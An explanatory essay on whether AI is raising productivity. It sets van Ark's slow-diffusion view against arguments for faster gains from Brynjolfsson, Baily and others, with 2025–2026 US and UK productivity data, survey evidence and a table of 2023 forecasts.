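Van Ark's policy proposals are mostly about productivity in general rather than AI. With Klaas de Vries and Dirk Pilat, he drew up a scheme that Baily and colleagues have since applied to the United States. It includes competition, investment in skills and capital, support for new technology, and openness to trade and foreign firms. He wants these policies to work together because any one can fail without the others. For example, more training will not help much in a town where no employer wants the skills.

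His main complaint about Britain is how its government works. In *Joining Up Pro-Productivity Policies in the UK*, a 2025 collection of 14 essays, van Ark, Millard and colleagues describe a system that is both too centralised and too fragmented. London controls most of education, transport and planning, while a changing mix of local bodies has too little money or authority to plan for their own areas. The Productivity Institute's *Rewire state to unlock productivity across the country* summarises the remedies: a single delivery unit with strong backing from the prime minister, more devolution, and public investment that fits with regional funding. According to this summary, spending on transport and energy should pay off in five to ten years, and spending on skills, housing and defence sooner.

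Governments often abandon such plans before then, so in *Could a new policy institution help solve the UK's productivity problem?* (2024), Valero and van Ark called for an institution to inform and coordinate productivity policy over the long term. In social care, Hoskins and van Ark want steadier funding, longer contracts with suppliers and inspectors who look at results as well as costs.

Coyle and colleagues' findings support the emphasis on management. If weak management is holding a firm back, a tax break for buying AI will not be enough. Van Ark's own research on market services gives less support to competition policy, since only telecommunications benefited from it. Competition may still matter for the kind of growth Allas describes, in which better firms take workers and customers from worse ones. Governments would then have to let some of the worse firms close.

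## The case for faster gains, and the evidence so far

Van Ark's forecast depends on AI spreading roughly as computers did. Some economists who accept his account of the history think AI will spread much faster, and by late 2026 they could cite stronger productivity growth in the United States and Britain.

### Networks, plain English and a "harvest phase"

Erik Brynjolfsson put the case to van Ark in The Productivity Institute's 2023 podcast. He agreed that AI would have a J-curve, because firms would still have to retrain people and redesign their work, but he thought they would need to do much less of this than in earlier waves. Companies had spent the previous decade or two building the networks and cloud services that AI runs on, which is why ChatGPT could reach 100 million users in about 60 days. People can also tell it what to do in plain English. Tera Allas added that many firms would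 adopt AI without noticing, because it would arrive inside software they already bought.

Brynjolfsson went further in a February 2026 Financial Times article, quoted in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The American government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. If fewer people than expected had produced that output, productivity must have risen. Brynjolfsson estimated that it grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He concluded that the United States was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve for a "harvest phase", although he said confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth.

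### AI as a research tool

An ordinary invention raises growth only while it spreads, and then growth falls back to its old rate. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI could raise growth for longer. They think it is probably a general-purpose technology and also an "invention in the method of invention", which, like the microscope, makes research more efficient.

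Suppose research adds 1% to a country's output per hour every year. A tool that makes every worker 5% more productive raises output per hour by 5% once, while a tool that makes researchers 20% more productive could raise annual growth from 1% to 1.2%. The faster growth would take about 25 years to add the same 5%, but it would keep adding after that, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find. So even if Baily and colleagues are right, the gains from faster research could be slow to show up in national figures.

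They describe how AI can fill gaps in imperfect images, analyse large bodies of text, simulate experiments and draft papers. There is less evidence that this has made research more productive. American AI patents rose by about half, but had reached that level by 2019, before ChatGPT. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI alongside research in their conference calls, which is better evidence of interest in AI than of results.

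Baily and colleagues share several of van Ark's worries. They expect firms that were digital from the start to benefit first, and think the size and timing of other firms' gains will depend on reorganisation. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge from computing came about fifty years later.

Van Ark discussed this article with Martin Baily and Diane Coyle in a 2026 episode of his podcast. The description in The Productivity Institute's *The Productivity Impetus from Generative AI* focuses on whether firms and economies can turn the use of AI into lasting productivity gains. This is close to the distinction he drew in 2023 between potential and realisation, so it gives no sign that he has changed his mind.

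### Agents that reorganise the firm

The most radical argument for fast gains is about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Much complementary investment is office work, such as putting a law firm's old files in order. If agents can do most of that work, the cost that van Ark expects to delay the gains will fall as the technology improves. Brynjolfsson says he has already found a small group of "power users" whose agents finish whole series of tasks in hours instead of weeks.

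Agents might also do research, including research on AI, so that each generation of models helps build the next. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view. If Patel is right, Perez's deployment phases, which lasted decades, are a poor guide to how long AI's will take.

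### Wide use, but not much of it

Brynjolfsson seems to have been right that firms would start using AI quickly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of businesses using it rose from 5% in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025. Surveys that reach more large companies give much higher figures. But Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which half of American workers had used AI at work and only 13% used it daily.

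The best evidence on results comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives were unpaid members of existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. In each country, they answered the same questions about AI's effects on their own firms over the past three years and its likely effects over the next three.

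In the revised version of the paper, 89% of executives report no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The share was more than 80% in the first version. Even if the 89% includes all the firms without AI (31% of the total), roughly five in six of the firms with AI had seen no effect.

The executives expected productivity to rise more over the next three years, by 1.4% on average and by 2.25% in the United States. They expected output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the average gain would come from selling more and half from employing fewer people. Executives may be poor judges of small effects, and they answered before the more capable agents of 2026 came out. Still, the survey fits van Ark's old distinction between adopting a tool quickly and getting better results from it.

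### What agents leave undone

Robert Inklaar of the University of Groningen, who worked with van Ark on market services, gives the main reply to the argument from agents. In *Productiviteitswinst door AI op microniveau levert nog geen macrowonder op* (2026), he explains why large gains on single tasks may add little to national growth. He draws on work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti about "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do and that hold up all the others.

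In the simplest case, a firm needs every task done in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $g$ times faster, the firm's output per hour rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/g}$$

Suppose AI can help with 60% of a firm's work. Doing that part ten times faster makes the firm 2.2 times as productive. Doing it a hundred times faster makes the firm only 2.5 times as productive, because people still spend as long as before on the other 40%. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary estimates, which use a more flexible version of this idea, AI makes output just 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060.

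The ceiling on the gain depends heavily on how much work AI leaves to people. If AI could help with 95% of the firm's work, the ceiling would be a twentyfold gain instead of two and a half. Patel and Inklaar differ mainly over this share, and AI's abilities are changing quickly. A well-known low forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could be used in 20% of work tasks and would pay for itself in only 23% of those, which is less than 5% of all tasks. Inklaar himself criticises this forecast because he thinks such estimates quickly go out of date when the complexity of the tasks that AI can handle alone doubles every four to seven months.

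Software development is an obvious place to look for weak links because agents are so good at it. Inklaar cites research by Demirer and colleagues finding that AI led to far more new code but a much smaller increase in finished projects and products on the market. People still had to decide what was worth building and get it to customers.

An experiment on 515 fast-growing start-ups gives more support to the case for fast gains. Kim and colleagues told some of the firms how similar companies had reorganised production around AI. According to Inklaar, those firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This supports van Ark's view that the organisation of work matters, but it also suggests that good advice can sometimes replace years of trial and error. Start-ups have few old routines to undo, though, so a bank or a hospital might gain much less.

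Fortune (2026) reported in July that Goldman Sachs had found investment in reorganising work growing more slowly than in the computer boom of the 1990s, and lagging further behind spending on hardware. Official statistics miss some of this investment, and an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible investment in 2026, but Goldman Sachs thought reorganisation was lagging even after allowing for that. Van Ark's argument implies that these firms will be disappointed. However, if agents make reorganisation cheap, firms could spend less on it and still see large gains. So far the executives' answers support van Ark's view.

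### American growth since 2022

Output per hour at American businesses outside farming is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. It rose by 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which reports figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In the third quarter it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the full year it rose by 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

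That is no faster than the average since 2019, which counts slightly against the idea of a harvest, although the comparison starts from an unusually strong quarter. Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7% productivity growth in 2025 also looks too high. The BLS's later figure, reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, is 2.1%. But he was right about the direction of the revisions. In March 2026 the BLS lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

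Brynjolfsson has also bet Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. He is well ahead, and by a rough calculation he would still win if growth fell to about 1% a year for the rest of the decade.

Winning wouldn't prove that generative AI was responsible. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson, thinks he will win but that generative AI is still too young to show up in national figures. Rock told the author of geekway, in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, that any effect visible now probably came from the machine learning of the 2010s. If so, the gains took about a decade to arrive, much as van Ark would expect. (Brynjolfsson and Rock also co-founded a company that advises businesses on AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.)

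Syverson is more cautious. In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organisation, he dates the faster growth to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, while Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at a higher rate after the pandemic. He concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause but may be contributing now.

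Syverson also tested whether productivity had picked up most in the sectors that use AI most. He measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, then checked whether that change correlated with the sector's AI use in 2025. The correlation was positive but weak enough to be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement despite little AI use. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that it is risky to drop an inconvenient sector from such a small sample.

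A rise in national productivity is hard to attribute to AI because nobody can observe the same economy without it. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that some of the growth could come from building data centres rather than using them well. Such capital deepening can't explain all of the growth, since Syverson finds the same pickup in total factor productivity (TFP). But TFP also rises when better firms replace worse ones or when businesses use their existing staff and equipment more fully.

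AI could also be helping productivity without visibly speeding up its growth. Baily and colleagues suggest that the gains from earlier digital technology may be fading, in which case generative AI has to offset that decline before total growth can rise. The J-curve would also hide some of AI's early benefits.

### Britain's new numbers

*Q3 2026*, an analysis by McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles for The Productivity Institute, reports that British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Output rose by 2.0% while hours worked fell by 0.5%. Part of Britain's earlier reported stagnation was a measurement error, so the improvement is less sharp than it looks.

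The Office for National Statistics had relied on a household survey that increasingly overestimated hours worked, so productivity, measured as output per hour, looked too low. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that a new method combining several sources raises estimated productivity growth for 2009–2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. The slowdown after the financial crisis was still serious, but smaller than previously estimated. Van Ark's British comparisons predate this revision, so they probably make the slowdown look worse than it was.

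Estimates of recent growth also depend on the data used. In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) estimated that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using payroll records, but by only 0.3% using the household survey.

On the new measure, output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 level. That is growth of about 1.2% a year, slightly less than the revised figure for the decade before. Britain has therefore had a good year or two but has not clearly moved to a higher rate of growth. Comparing the new figures with the old 0.7% would show an acceleration, but mostly because the method changed.

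Sandra Batten of the Bank of England looked for AI's effects within British industries in *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, an August 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog. Batten found that computer programming and consultancy added 0.10 percentage points a year to national productivity growth in 2023–25, up from 0.01 in 2010–19. Between the same periods, information services, which include data processing and hosting, went from reducing growth to adding 0.06 points. The American computer boom also began in the industries that made the technology, so the British gains could be an early stage of the same pattern.

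There is less sign of gains among the industries that only use AI. Office administration and business services improved, but finance pulled national productivity growth down despite using AI heavily. Across all industries, those that used AI more tended to improve more. However, AI use accounted for only about 10% of the differences between industries, and the link narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Batten presents the link as a correlation that can't show whether AI caused the improvement. Her figures also came out before the new hours data, which so far cover only the whole economy.

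### The 2023 forecasts so far

In the 2023 podcast, van Ark read out several forecasts of how much AI would add to productivity growth. The table lists them as he described them.

| Forecast | Extra growth (percentage points a year) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 (range 0.3 to 2.9) | Ten years |
| McKinsey, generative AI alone | 0.1 to 0.6 | To 2040 |
| McKinsey, with other technologies | 0.2 to 3.3 | To 2040 |
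| Brookings | About 0.9 to 1.8 | Twenty years |

Annual US productivity growth is about 0.7 percentage points higher than before the pandemic. Even if AI had caused all of that increase, the gain would be less than half of Goldman Sachs's central forecast and below the Brookings range, though just above McKinsey's range for generative AI. AI's contribution is presumably smaller, because the faster growth began before ChatGPT.

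It is too early to call the higher forecasts wrong, because they cover ten years or more. Brynjolfsson, who worked on the Brookings report, said at the time that adoption could take years. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.66% to American TFP over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small an effect to detect reliably in national statistics.

Van Ark gave no number of his own in the episode. He called the forecasts "our best estimates for the time being" and stressed that they depended on how quickly organisations adopted AI together with other technologies. The easiest forecast to check comes from the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, who expect gains of a little under 0.5 points a year, or 0.75 in the United States, over three years ending around the start of 2029.
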